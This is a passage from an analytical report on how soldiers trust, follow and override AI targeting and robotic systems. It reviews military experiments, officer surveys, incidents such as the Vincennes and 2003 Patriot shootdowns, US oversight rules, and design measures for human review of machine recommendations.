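Researchers have since looked for signs of trust that they can monitor throughout a mission. In *Potential Indicators of Team Trust* (2023), Crowell, Forster and colleagues examined about 300 measurements of soldiers in a combat-vehicle simulator, including brain activity and speech. Several correlated with soldiers' trust in the automation, including heart rate, breathing rate and where they looked. But even if none of the 300 were related to trust, about 15 would be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance for any one questionnaire. The researchers also compared the measurements with trust ratings,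 which don't reliably predict whether a soldier will take over.

### Marines who trained their own robot

Marines may be more willing to let a robot act by itself if they have helped to train it. Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues (2020), in *This is my robot*, tested this with 40 infantry Marines at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina. All played a video game in which they controlled a small ground robot. Nineteen believed they were training its behaviour, while the other 21 were only learning what an off-the-shelf robot could do.

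Each Marine then chose whether a real robot should scout a courtyard and search a building autonomously or under the Marine's remote control. Whatever the Marine chose, a hidden researcher drove the robot, and the researchers told anyone who chose remote control that it was broken. For the training group, the hidden researcher imitated how each Marine had played the game.

Twelve of the 19 Marines who thought they had trained the robot chose autonomy (63%), compared with nine of the other 21 (43%). If training made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in six. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 10 points in favour of the off-the-shelf robot to about 50 points in favour of the trained one. Bad weather cut the experiment short, so the sample was smaller than the researchers wanted.

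Other measures showed no sign that training increased trust. While the robot worked, the Marines counted blocks on a screen, a task meant to stand in for a squad leader's other duties. Both groups looked away from this task to check the robot's camera feed about 37 times on average. The training group rated its trust at 4.8 out of 7 and the other group at 5.0, a difference that was not statistically significant.

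This is one of the few exercises that compared trust with a choice about control. Marines who chose autonomy later rated their trust at 5.0, and those who chose remote control rated theirs at 4.7. That difference wasn't significant either, and it may have come from telling the second group that the remote control was broken.

The training group spent about 28% longer on the game. Yurkovich and colleagues think this may mean Marines would prefer a robot they had trained, but training a robot may simply take longer than learning to drive one.

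The researchers also suggest that the "IKEA effect", people's tendency to value things they helped make, could increase trust. That would be useful only if the robot deserved it, because a Marine who trusts a robot for the effort put into training it may be slower to stop it when it goes wrong. The experiment couldn't test this because the researchers didn't stage any mistakes. At the end, they asked each Marine whether they would send a team of Marines across the courtyard whatever the robot's status, but they don't report how many hesitated or refused.

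Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* rightly calls the experiment inconclusive. The article still concludes that letting troops help design a robot's behaviour is probably better than giving them an unfamiliar robot. That may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

### Filming soldiers with AI weapons

Army researchers have since collected much richer records of soldiers using armed robots. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with a total of 114 soldiers, mostly infantry.

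| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top wargame | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with those the Army might have in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled drones, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual missions | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Took part in mock battles, in which 11 of them used an armed drone |
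| Engineering exercises | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon missions |
| Live-fire tests | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18 soldiers) or trained with an armed four-legged robot (6) |

Many of the 114 soldiers never used an armed robot in the field. The researchers attached cameras and microphones to some soldiers and followed units through planning, mock battles and the discussions afterwards. These recordings could show what a soldier saw and said just before taking over. In 2025 the team was still analysing them and published no counts of overrides.

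The team also wrote a new trust questionnaire because existing ones didn't deal with weapons in battle. Soldiers compared AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire and carrying out kill orders without supervision. The researchers found that the questions didn't group together as a measure of trust should. They concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or covered two things at once. Its scores would therefore be a poor substitute for counts of what soldiers did.

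The live-fire tests could have revealed more, because the researchers assigned soldiers to three groups whose drones differed in how well they performed. If soldiers' trust matches a drone's performance, those with the worst drone should rely on it least. But Mezzacappa and colleagues don't report results for the three groups. The test ended when all three drones had broken, and because the four-legged robot malfunctioned, only four of its six users could adjust its sights and finish a round of practice. Soldiers who refused to rely on such equipment might have been judging it correctly.

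### The human role at Fort Knox

The driverless vehicles at Fort Knox in October 2026 had much more freedom to move than to attack. Campbell and Slayton report that one used satellite images to climb a hill and stopped when it spotted a possible target. Two others then moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away. The operator had to decide whether to launch an explosive drone.

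That describes the operator's authority, not how the operator used it. Campbell and Slayton don't report how many targets were proposed, or how often the operator refused or took over. The event was a demonstration for the US military's European Command, which wanted to know whether such vehicles could find enemy forces ahead of its troops. It wasn't designed to test the operator's judgment.

The Army describes a similar limit on a counter-drone turret that it prepared to test at Fort Bragg in August 2026. According to the U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*, the turret tracks drones by sound and sight, but a human has to authorise its response. This too describes what the person is supposed to do.

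DARPA's RACER programme, which developed the Fort Knox vehicles, aimed for about one driving intervention by an operator every 10 kilometres at an average of 29 kilometres an hour, according to Army Recognition's *US Army to test new RACER robot breacher*. That is roughly one every 21 minutes. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that a cavalry regiment playing the enemy used RACER vehicles for long-range scouting at Fort Irwin, California, in November 2025.

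Few interventions usually mean that a self-driving vehicle is driving well, because people tend to step in when it gets stuck or goes the wrong way. When a robot is choosing targets, though, few interventions may mean that the operator is approving its mistakes. The organisers of a firing-range exercise know which targets are hostile, so they could check for this by separately recording how often operators reject valid targets and invalid ones.

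## How far do these findings apply to real combat?

The experiments are probably a better guide to what sways soldiers than to how often soldiers will override a machine in war. No military has published a count of overrides in combat, so researchers can't check the experimental rates against real ones. Surveys of soldiers and investigations of disasters fill some of the gap, but they show less about individual decisions than people often assume. For example, the *Vincennes* disaster was not really a case of a crew rejecting a machine's correct answer, though it is the best-known example given.

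### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College, the group from which the American military will draw its future generals and admirals. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented examples with randomly varied features so that a researcher can estimate the effect of each feature separately. Nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings, according to Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

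Each officer imagined a large war against an equally strong enemy and rated nine versions of an AI technology that the Army was using in it. The versions differed in nine ways:

- whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or gathering intelligence
- its precision
- its autonomy
- how many civilians died
- how many soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
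- who regulated it
- which other country had adopted it

Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Version | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Maximum | 0.70 |
| Precision | Moderate | 0.59 |
| Autonomy | Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Autonomy | Full | 0.59 |
| Purpose | Gathering intelligence | 0.68 |
| Contribution to the mission | High | 0.67 |
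| Soldiers saved | Fewest | 0.58 |
| Civilian deaths | Most | 0.47 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust, which was 0.31 lower (about 1.2 points on the original scale) with the most deaths than with the fewest. Officers were especially wary of fully autonomous systems that carried out strikes. They trusted a technology more if it was subject to international regulation than if nobody regulated it, but whether China or Russia also had it made little difference.

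The largest effect in the survey came from the number of civilians killed, which an operator deciding whether to stop a strike doesn't yet know. The operator might know the system's precision and autonomy, but these changed officers' trust by less than half a point out of five.

It is also unclear what kind of decision the officers had in mind. The 2026 paper presents the survey results as evidence about strategy, while the earlier article presents them as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield. The scenario described a technology in use during a war, but officers were not asked to follow or reject anything the technology recommended.

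### Supporting a weapon without trusting it

A separate experiment, also with war college officers, suggests that an officer can want the military to adopt a technology without trusting it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, divided officers into five groups. Four groups each read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a version that didn't specify the type of decision or oversight. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

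When AI made strategic decisions without human oversight, officers' trust and support were both more than 18% lower than in the fifth group, which rated an unspecified version. But officers' support for battlefield AI without human oversight was about 6.5% higher than the fifth group's support, and significantly higher than their trust in it.

Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept such weapons because they expect faster targeting to win future wars. The two attitudes may not be contradictory, since an officer could think a weapon unreliable and still prefer having it to facing an enemy who has one. But the finding means that support for buying a weapon is a poor measure of how readily officers would follow it, because someone who wants a system but distrusts it might override it constantly.

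### What soldiers ask for

For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues surveyed more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, between December 2023 and September 2024. Some answered in person after mock battles and others online. Their views on autonomous weapons ranged from never using one to letting AI identify, target and attack by itself. In general, they were more comfortable with AI finding targets than attacking them. They expected such weapons to make a unit deadlier and reduce its workload, but they didn't regard them as comrades. Some thought they would have to stay close to the weapon and watch it more carefully than usual. Soldiers also wanted an emergency stop.

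The researchers also asked how confident an AI would have to be before a soldier acted on its output. The average answer was between 70% and 80%. In written answers to a different questionnaire, soldiers wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100% for friendly troops and civilians.

These numbers imply very different views of a wrongful strike. Let *p* be the chance that a target is genuine, and let a wrongful strike again be *C* times as bad as a missed target. Firing is worthwhile if

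*p* > *C*(1 − *p*), that is, if *p*/(1 − *p*) > *C*

Someone who fires only above 75% confidence is treating a wrongful strike as three times as bad as a missed target, and someone who requires 90% is treating it as nine times as bad. No finite value of *C* would justify requiring 100%.

Part of the difference comes from the questions. Only 22 soldiers answered the main questionnaire about confidence, and it covered several stages of an attack, so some answers may have been about taking a closer look rather than firing. Soldiers' answers evidently depend a great deal on what a researcher asks, so they are a poor basis for predicting when a soldier would stop a particular strike. Mezzacappa and colleagues recommend asking soldiers about specific weapons after they have used them, to rely less on "abstract theoretical speculations".

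### Why opinions may not predict overrides

An officer who insists on human oversight is saying who should decide, which doesn't show what that person will do. An operator who approves every target would technically provide that oversight.

Low trust doesn't reliably lead people to override a robot. In the building searches, cadets followed most of the advice from a robot they said they distrusted.

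Survey respondents can say they would override a machine without having to find the time and attention it takes. If, for example, an operator needs 30 seconds to check a target and the software proposes four targets a minute, the operator can check only half of them, however strongly they believe in oversight.

### How a laboratory differs from a battlefield

Many of the people who deferred most to robots were students or online volunteers, so the studies probably exaggerate how much experienced soldiers would defer. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. In a version of Lushenko's survey for the Modern War Institute, nearly 500 students in officer training at American universities trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate technology, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. Both comparisons suggest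 that experience or skill makes people harder to sway, though neither isolates the effect of experience or skill from other differences between the groups.

Long experience with a reliable machine could instead make people more likely to follow its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review that found people follow more wrong advice from consistently accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varies. The robots in the drone and building experiments were wrong between a fifth and half of the time. An operator who has seen a system get a thousand targets right may be less prepared for its next mistake. None of the military experiments compared new operators with experienced operators of the same system.

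Because no lives were at stake, the studies could overstate or understate how readily people comply in real combat. The West Point survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes, and nobody was in danger if they misjudged an aircraft. With lives at stake, people would probably check advice more carefully if they had time, and would be slower to accept that someone they thought was a civilian was an enemy. But soldiers may also be protecting their own lives, which would make it more frightening to dismiss a machine's warning of an attack. Real combat might therefore make people less compliant when a machine proposes killing someone far away, but more compliant when it warns that someone is about to kill them. *Black Box Warfare* varied the expected harm to civilians, but only in hypothetical strikes, since no ethical experiment could use real ones.

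Most participants also had no commander. Soldiers whose commander has told them to rely on a machine will probably comply with it more than volunteers do, in which case the experiments understate compliance. If a commander punishes wrongful strikes but not missed targets, soldiers would comply less, and the experiments would overstate compliance. Kahn and colleagues point to research showing that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, which would give an officer who fears blame another reason to refuse to fire.

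The closest thing to a test of orders is a pilot questionnaire by Mezzacappa and colleagues. It asked how confident an AI would need to be under "weapons tight" rules, which generally allow soldiers to fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" rules, which allow them to fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly. Only ten soldiers answered it, and none had to carry out an order.

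Tired and frightened people probably check a machine's decisions less. The effect on overrides depends on what the weapon does if they do nothing. A weapon that fires unless someone stops it will fire more often under a tired supervisor, while one that waits for approval might fire less, unless the operator starts approving targets without looking. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey didn't reproduce lost sleep or anxiety. The aircraft experiments limited people's time, but not in a way that isolates the effect of time pressure. No experiment on following a machine's advice compared the decisions of soldiers kept awake for two nights with those of rested soldiers.

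People in experiments usually know that someone is recording them. In a laboratory, this probably makes them more compliant, because they may think the researchers want them to follow the robot. Some people with a robot coach talked back to it when they thought they were alone. In a military exercise, being watched may make soldiers less compliant, because they have a reason to look careful in front of their superiors. None of the studies compared the same task with and without an observer. Combat can be recorded too. The computers on the *Vincennes* recorded what its sensors had detected, which is how investigators discovered that the crew had reported the opposite.

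### What happened on the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighter jets also used. About seven minutes after the ship detected the airliner, the captain decided to fire.

Kahn and colleagues claim that the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. Their source is CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, an earlier report from a Georgetown University research centre with the same lead author. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) contradicts this claim. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, writes in it that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of an aircraft, and that this was a matter for human judgment.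 Aegis did correctly detect that the aircraft was climbing.

The crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter because an operator had picked up a military identification signal. The signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had pointed the equipment at the airport and had to adjust it by hand to follow the airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Aegis also picked up the airliner's civilian signal, but Iranian military aircraft were known to send both kinds of signal. An officer had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule, but the sailor didn't find it, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the flight was late.

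Shortly before the captain fired, a crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, though his display should have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the reports on without looking at his own display, which would also have shown the climb. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and considered reliable. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screen he was using couldn't show altitude in real time.

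On the *Vincennes*, one man reported the opposite of what his instruments showed, and the adviser believed him without checking. So nobody considered what the instruments showed and then decided to overrule them. The adviser's trust in his crewmate somewhat resembles the Israeli personnel's preference for intelligence from people, except that the adviser never compared the two sources.

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought the report alone was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was flying towards the ship from a military airfield and not answering warnings.

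Crist accepted a medical team's suggestion that fatigue, stress and a firm expectation of attack had led the crew member to misperceive the data. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* says instead that the captain asked about the aircraft using a track number that the computer had since reassigned to an American jet, which really was descending. An airport's history page is a weak source for this, but if the claim is true, the crew gave the captain a correct reading for the wrong aircraft, and the computer system helped cause the mistake.

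### Patriot crews in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. These cases are better examples of people going along with a machine's mistake, but the crews may not have made the same kind of choice both times.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, as Breaking Defense (2017) reported. According to the same article, when Patriot hit the Tornado, batteries were in a mode that fired automatically unless a person intervened, so the crew's error was failing to intervene. CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person followed its wrong advice by confirming an attack on a target it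 had misidentified. The F-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced measures to put people firmly in control.

A natural tendency to trust machines probably doesn't explain all of this, because the crews were partly doing what the Army had taught them. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said that training consisted of "rote drills" rather than practice in judgment. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that the battery that hit the Tornado was also waiting for its communications equipment, so its crew had fewer ways to check. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes much of the responsibility to a disconnect between the Army and the contractors who developed the software, and makes a similar argument about the *Vincennes*.

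The crews also faced far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles, an imbalance that the experiments left out. Brookings reports that the first 30 days of combat included nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the system had detected all nine missiles and mistaken only one flight in 1,000 for a threat, it would have given nine correct warnings and 41 false ones, and a crew that believed every warning would have been wrong 82% of the time. With one mistake in 10,000 flights, about 31% of warnings would still have been false. This is only an illustration, because many flights never came near a Patriot battery. But half the targets in the drone experiments were enemies, so participants never had to work with a system that rarely misidentifies aircraft but whose warnings are still often false.

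### Lavender and Minab

Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve targets from Lavender were probably wrong. If true, those reports, which put the time at about 20 seconds, would suggest that human approval meant very little. Citing later press coverage, Kahn and colleagues write that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

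If so, the most important human choice came before any operator saw a target. An operator who approves a target because it meets the commander's standard is following the commander at least as much as the software. Neither account gives the number of targets operators rejected or the number they approved in error. Without those figures, even a confirmed average of 20 seconds couldn't show how often operators deferred to the software when it was wrong.

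There is even less public evidence about the Minab school strike. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. That could be true even if the press reports of ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI are right, since software can work as designed on old data while people trust the result too much. But these accounts don't establish whether the software recommended the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike could see, or whether that person had any reason to object. If a superior ignored someone's warning, part of the failure was in how people responded to each other. Minab is therefore not yet a confirmed case of a person following a machine's wrong recommendation.

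### What disasters can and can't add

Investigations can uncover causes that an experimenter might not think to include, such as a trusted colleague's false report or a screen that doesn't show altitude. The *Vincennes* and Patriot cases show that trained crews in real combat can neglect correct data from a machine and go along with its mistakes. These cases can't show which error is more common, because people investigate wrongful strikes and seldom hear about the ones an operator prevented.

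As before, let *N* be the number of targets a system proposes, *a* the share it gets right and *d* the chance that a person overrides a wrong one. Then:

wrongful strikes = *N*(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

Suppose a system proposes 10,000 targets and 20 wrongful strikes follow. The system might have been wrong 20 times, with operators catching none of its mistakes, or wrong 200 times, with operators catching 180. Human oversight prevented no wrongful strikes in the first case and 90% of them in the second, so the number of wrongful strikes alone can't show how well oversight worked.

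Scharre's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* reports that American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in Iran and used AI to help prioritise targets. We can't tell from a count of strikes how many of those targets software proposed, or how many other proposed targets people rejected.

A military could record every rejected target, but it would often not know which rejections were justified. If an operator calls off a strike on a house, nobody may ever find out who was inside. Investigators would have to check a random sample of both approved and rejected targets to establish, as far as they could, what had been there.

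## What do the findings imply for the design of human-robot units?

Designers should help soldiers tell a robot's good advice from its bad advice, rather than making them more trusting or more sceptical overall. The best-supported way to do this is to have the robot display the probability that each verdict is correct, provided that figure is accurate. Many other plausible measures have little or no military evidence to support them, and some could make a unit perform worse. Current rules leave the choice largely to the armed forces.

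### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main American rule, requires armed systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see which actions are theirs and which are the system's, and switch functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The armed services must also certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment.

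The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, such as a scout robot that wrongly classifies a building as safe. It also doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, which may exclude targeting software that only makes recommendations. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should extend its definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that selects targets and directs the weapons.

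Most new autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. Some supervised systems that defend against sudden attacks on bases, ships or vehicles are exempt, although their operators have very little time to stop a mistake.

The directive's wording may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's actions and take corrective action "as needed". A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update could put servicemembers and allies at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce that risk if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' judgment.

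Congress was considering more detailed rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft would require a way for operators to intervene, adequate monitoring data, and records of how a system selected its targets. The House version was less specific, and that summer it was unclear whether the Senate's wording would become law.

International texts deal with automation bias more directly. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that two of them mention it: the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, and the draft text of a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. The declaration, a non-binding set of principles that the United States launched in 2023, addresses automation bias through training, so that people who use or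 approve military AI understand its limits well enough to judge when to rely on it.

Governments also disagree about the general standard. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. Neither phrase is specific enough for a designer to work out what to put on an operator's screen.

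All of these rules, including the call for corrective action "as needed", depend on someone being able to tell when the machine is wrong. The robot in the drone experiments would have met a requirement for clear controls and a way to refuse, but it showed participants nothing to help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### How to tell whether a measure helps

Many safeguards make people override a machine more often, whether it is wrong or right. For example, a robot might be right in 90% of two-option cases, with operators who override 40% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. If a new safeguard leads them to override 70% of the wrong answers, whether the team makes fewer errors overall depends on how many more right answers they also override.

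| | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Correct decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 0% | 0% | 900 |
| Before the measure | 40% | 2% | 922 |
| After, with a small side effect | 70% | 4% | 934 |
| After, with a moderate side effect | 70% | 6% | 916 |
| After, with a large side effect | 70% | 10% | 880 |

In every version, the measure leads the operator to correct 30 more of the robot's mistakes. At 4%, the operator also wrongly overrides 18 more right answers, so the unit gets 12 more answers right overall. At 6%, the operator wrongly overrides 36 more, so the unit gets 6 fewer right, although it still does better than the robot alone. At 10%, the unit would do better with no operator.

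The robot gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so the measure helps only if

rise in *d* > 9 × rise in *f*

where *d* and *f* are again the chances of overriding wrong and right advice. A 30-point rise in *d* therefore justifies a rise in *f* of no more than about 3.3 points.

If a wrongful strike is worse than a missed target, a measure can be worthwhile even when it reduces accuracy. Suppose that all 1,000 verdicts are recommendations to strike. The version with the large side effect prevents 30 wrongful strikes and loses 72 valid targets, which is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than 2.4 times as bad as a missed target. But if all 1,000 are recommendations to hold fire, the same change in behaviour causes 72 more wrongful strikes and hits only 30 more targets. A unit should therefore add checks before any strike, including one against the robot's advice, and make it easy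 to hold fire.

### Which measures have military evidence?

In this table, a military task includes a simulation in which civilians played soldiers.

| Measure | Evidence from military tasks |
|---|---|
| Record the person's judgment first | Researchers often use this step but haven't compared it with showing the advice first |
| Give advice only on request | None known; borrowed from civilian decision aids |
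| Show source data and uncertainty | Confidence figures improved decisions; the effect of source data on accuracy is unclear |
| State reliability by condition | Only a test of describing an adviser as tested or untested |
| Limit humanlike speech | A small effect in one drone experiment |
| Train with planted errors | None known; borrowed from airport security |
| Set a minimum review time | None known; borrowed from civilian decision aids |
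| Choose between approval and veto | No direct comparison, only accidents and exercises |

### Deciding first and asking for advice

An operator who records a judgment before seeing the robot's verdict has to assess the evidence independently. However, recording a judgment first doesn't make people stick to it. Holbrook and colleagues had every participant decide first, and most still changed their judgment when the robot disagreed. Even more might have agreed with the robot if they had seen its answer first, but the study had no such group for comparison.

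With both answers on record, a unit could send disagreements to a second person who has seen neither answer. If the robot and both people are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time. But if the robot is right 95% of the time and each person only 70%, the majority will be right 88.9% of the time, less often than the robot alone. Two people looking at the same misleading picture will also tend to make the same mistake, so the real benefit would be smaller.

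Having operators decide before they see the software's assessment takes time, and it is difficult when the software searches an area too large for any person to cover. The software could still show the operator a location and the raw images before showing whether it has classified the site as a target.

A robot that gave advice only on request would not interrupt people who are already sure. But the people most likely to ask would be the unsure ones, who were also the most easily swayed in the drone experiments, and people who were confident but wrong would never see the correction. The Australian cadets who apparently shot most of the strangers carrying cameras might not have asked for help, since they could see the strangers for themselves. On-request advice therefore suits tasks in which people know when they are likely to be wrong, but it is a poor choice for warnings about danger, because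 a soldier who hasn't noticed a threat has no reason to ask about it.

### Showing doubt as well as data

A confidence figure helps people choose which of a robot's verdicts to question. In the building searches, it clearly improved people's decisions. Reports from two sensors barely improved them, because the reports didn't help people recognise the robot's mistakes.

A system could meet the directive's requirement for feedback on "system status" without making this distinction. An operator who sees a light showing that the camera is working still can't tell whether an identification is doubtful. The display should show information that helps the operator tell good verdicts from bad ones, such as a low probability, a disagreement between two sensors, or the date of the intelligence. The date would be especially useful if press accounts are right that outdated intelligence contributed to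 the Minab strike.

The figure has to be accurate, which is hard to achieve in conditions the machine's designers never tested. Even an accurate statement of doubt can make people reject good advice, and reading source data takes attention away from other work. An army shouldn't adopt a display just because its officers approve more strikes with it, since the Israeli study didn't establish whether source data helps them reject bad targets.

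### Saying where the robot works

An overall accuracy figure can hide the cases in which people should rely on their own judgment. Suppose a robot is right 98% of the time in clear air and 58% of the time in smoke, and one case in five involves smoke. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If a soldier is right 75% of the time in smoke, the unit can follow the robot in clear air and the soldier in smoke, and be right 93.4% of the time. To do this, the soldier only has to notice the smoke, not spot the robot's individual errors.

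Telling people in which conditions a robot is reliable is therefore one of the more promising measures, but the military evidence for it is indirect. Defense One reports that West Point cadets were more likely than the public to use the AI tool's own confidence indicators. But Kahn and colleagues told cadets only how far the adviser's testing had gone, not the conditions in which it was reliable.

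The main difficulty is the amount of testing required. To establish with 95% confidence that a robot errs less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 trials without an error. For ten combinations of weather, terrain and target, they would need about 3,000 trials, and the results could become outdated if the enemy changed its camouflage. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, which would make it harder to measure these error rates.

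### A plainer voice

Limiting humanlike speech should reduce the social pressure to agree, but people will still overtrust a plain display. In the drone experiments, a box that gave its opinion only as text changed nearly as many minds as the robots that talked. Appearance had a larger effect in the virtual emergencies at UC Merced, but those were not combat tasks.

Speech is useful to soldiers who need to keep their eyes on a street or their hands on a weapon. A sensible compromise is to let a robot speak but not let it thank people for changing their minds, question a decision to withdraw, or apologise for an unrepaired fault. Such remarks may change how people feel about the robot but don't help them judge whether it is right this time.

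### Practising with planted errors

Trainers can prepare people for a reliable robot's rare mistakes by secretly inserting errors into an exercise and then explaining the clues that people missed. Airport security uses a similar method to keep screeners alert, with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

CSET argues that training, along with design and procedures, can reduce automation bias, but the West Point study didn't test a training course. An army could test one by having half of its operators practice with advice that contains planted errors, then measuring how often each group overrides right and wrong advice on new cases.

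If trainers plant too many errors, soldiers may learn to distrust a reliable robot. A soldier who practises with a robot that is wrong 30% of the time will probably override too often when the real one is wrong 2% of the time. Trainers can use a high error rate to teach soldiers what mistakes look like, but they should tell them the rate is artificial and finish with practice at a realistic one. They also have to keep invented targets out of live operations.

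Planted errors also let trainers measure *d* and *f*, because the trainers know the right answers. With fifty planted errors, they could estimate the share that operators catch to within about 14 percentage points. That estimate would be imprecise, but no military has published even that much about real operations.

### A minimum time for review

A minimum review time stops an operator from approving a target the instant it appears, but it doesn't ensure that the operator uses the time well. In the drone experiments, participants could take as long as they wanted over their first answer, but they had nothing more to check. A minimum review time is likely to help only if the operator can examine further evidence during it.

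Delay also lets valid targets escape. The measure with the small side effect prevents 30 wrongful strikes in 1,000 recommendations but makes operators reject 18 more valid targets. If the review also lets 5% of the remaining valid targets get away, another 43 are lost. The measure is then worthwhile only if a wrongful strike is at least about twice as bad as a missed target. Most people would probably accept that ratio when the target is a building, but perhaps not when it is a missile flying towards a crowded base.

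### Approval before action or a veto during it

If the operator isn't paying attention, an attack that needs approval won't happen, but one that proceeds unless vetoed will. The better default therefore depends on what the machine would do in the cases nobody manages to check.

If operators don't review 200 of 1,000 recommended strikes, and 90% of those 200 are on valid targets, a system that requires approval misses 180 valid targets. A system that strikes unless vetoed hits those targets but also carries out 20 wrongful strikes. Approval is better if a wrongful strike is more than nine times as bad as a missed target. If 99% were on valid targets, a wrongful strike would have to be more than 99 times as bad.

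The relevant accuracy here is the share of the machine's proposed attacks that are right, which can be low even if the machine seldom misidentifies anything. In the earlier illustration based on Patriot, if a crew that could only veto attacks missed all 50 warnings, the system would fire on 41 friendly aircraft and nine missiles.

Each arrangement can also fail for technical reasons. Approval needs a working connection to the operator, which an enemy can jam. A veto needs a stop control that works immediately, and during the Wingman trials one gun kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. None of the studies compared approval with a veto on the same task, so the choice between them rests on this reasoning and a few accidents. Buyers at least need to know which arrangement they are getting. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*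 warns that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" weapons with "operator-supervised" ones.

### Faster decisions or time to refuse?

People who want fewer interventions argue that human attention is becoming the bottleneck. CSIS reports that a single strike with a small drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, and argues that operators won't be able to keep up with the data or the speed of decisions in future wars. It also argues that waiting has a downside, because Russia is already learning from its use of autonomous drones.

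A rule that gives people more control can make them less safe in some situations. Kahn gives the example of catapult launches of the Navy's F/A-18 jet. Pilots don't touch the control stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

A catapult launch is unusually suitable for automation because engineers know exactly what a good launch looks like, crews repeat it constantly, and everyone sees at once if it goes wrong. By contrast, an army may never learn whether a house it targeted contained fighters or a family. The case for preventing people from intervening is strong where tests have shown that their interventions do more harm than good, but nobody has published equivalent tests for targeting, so the same case can't simply be applied there.

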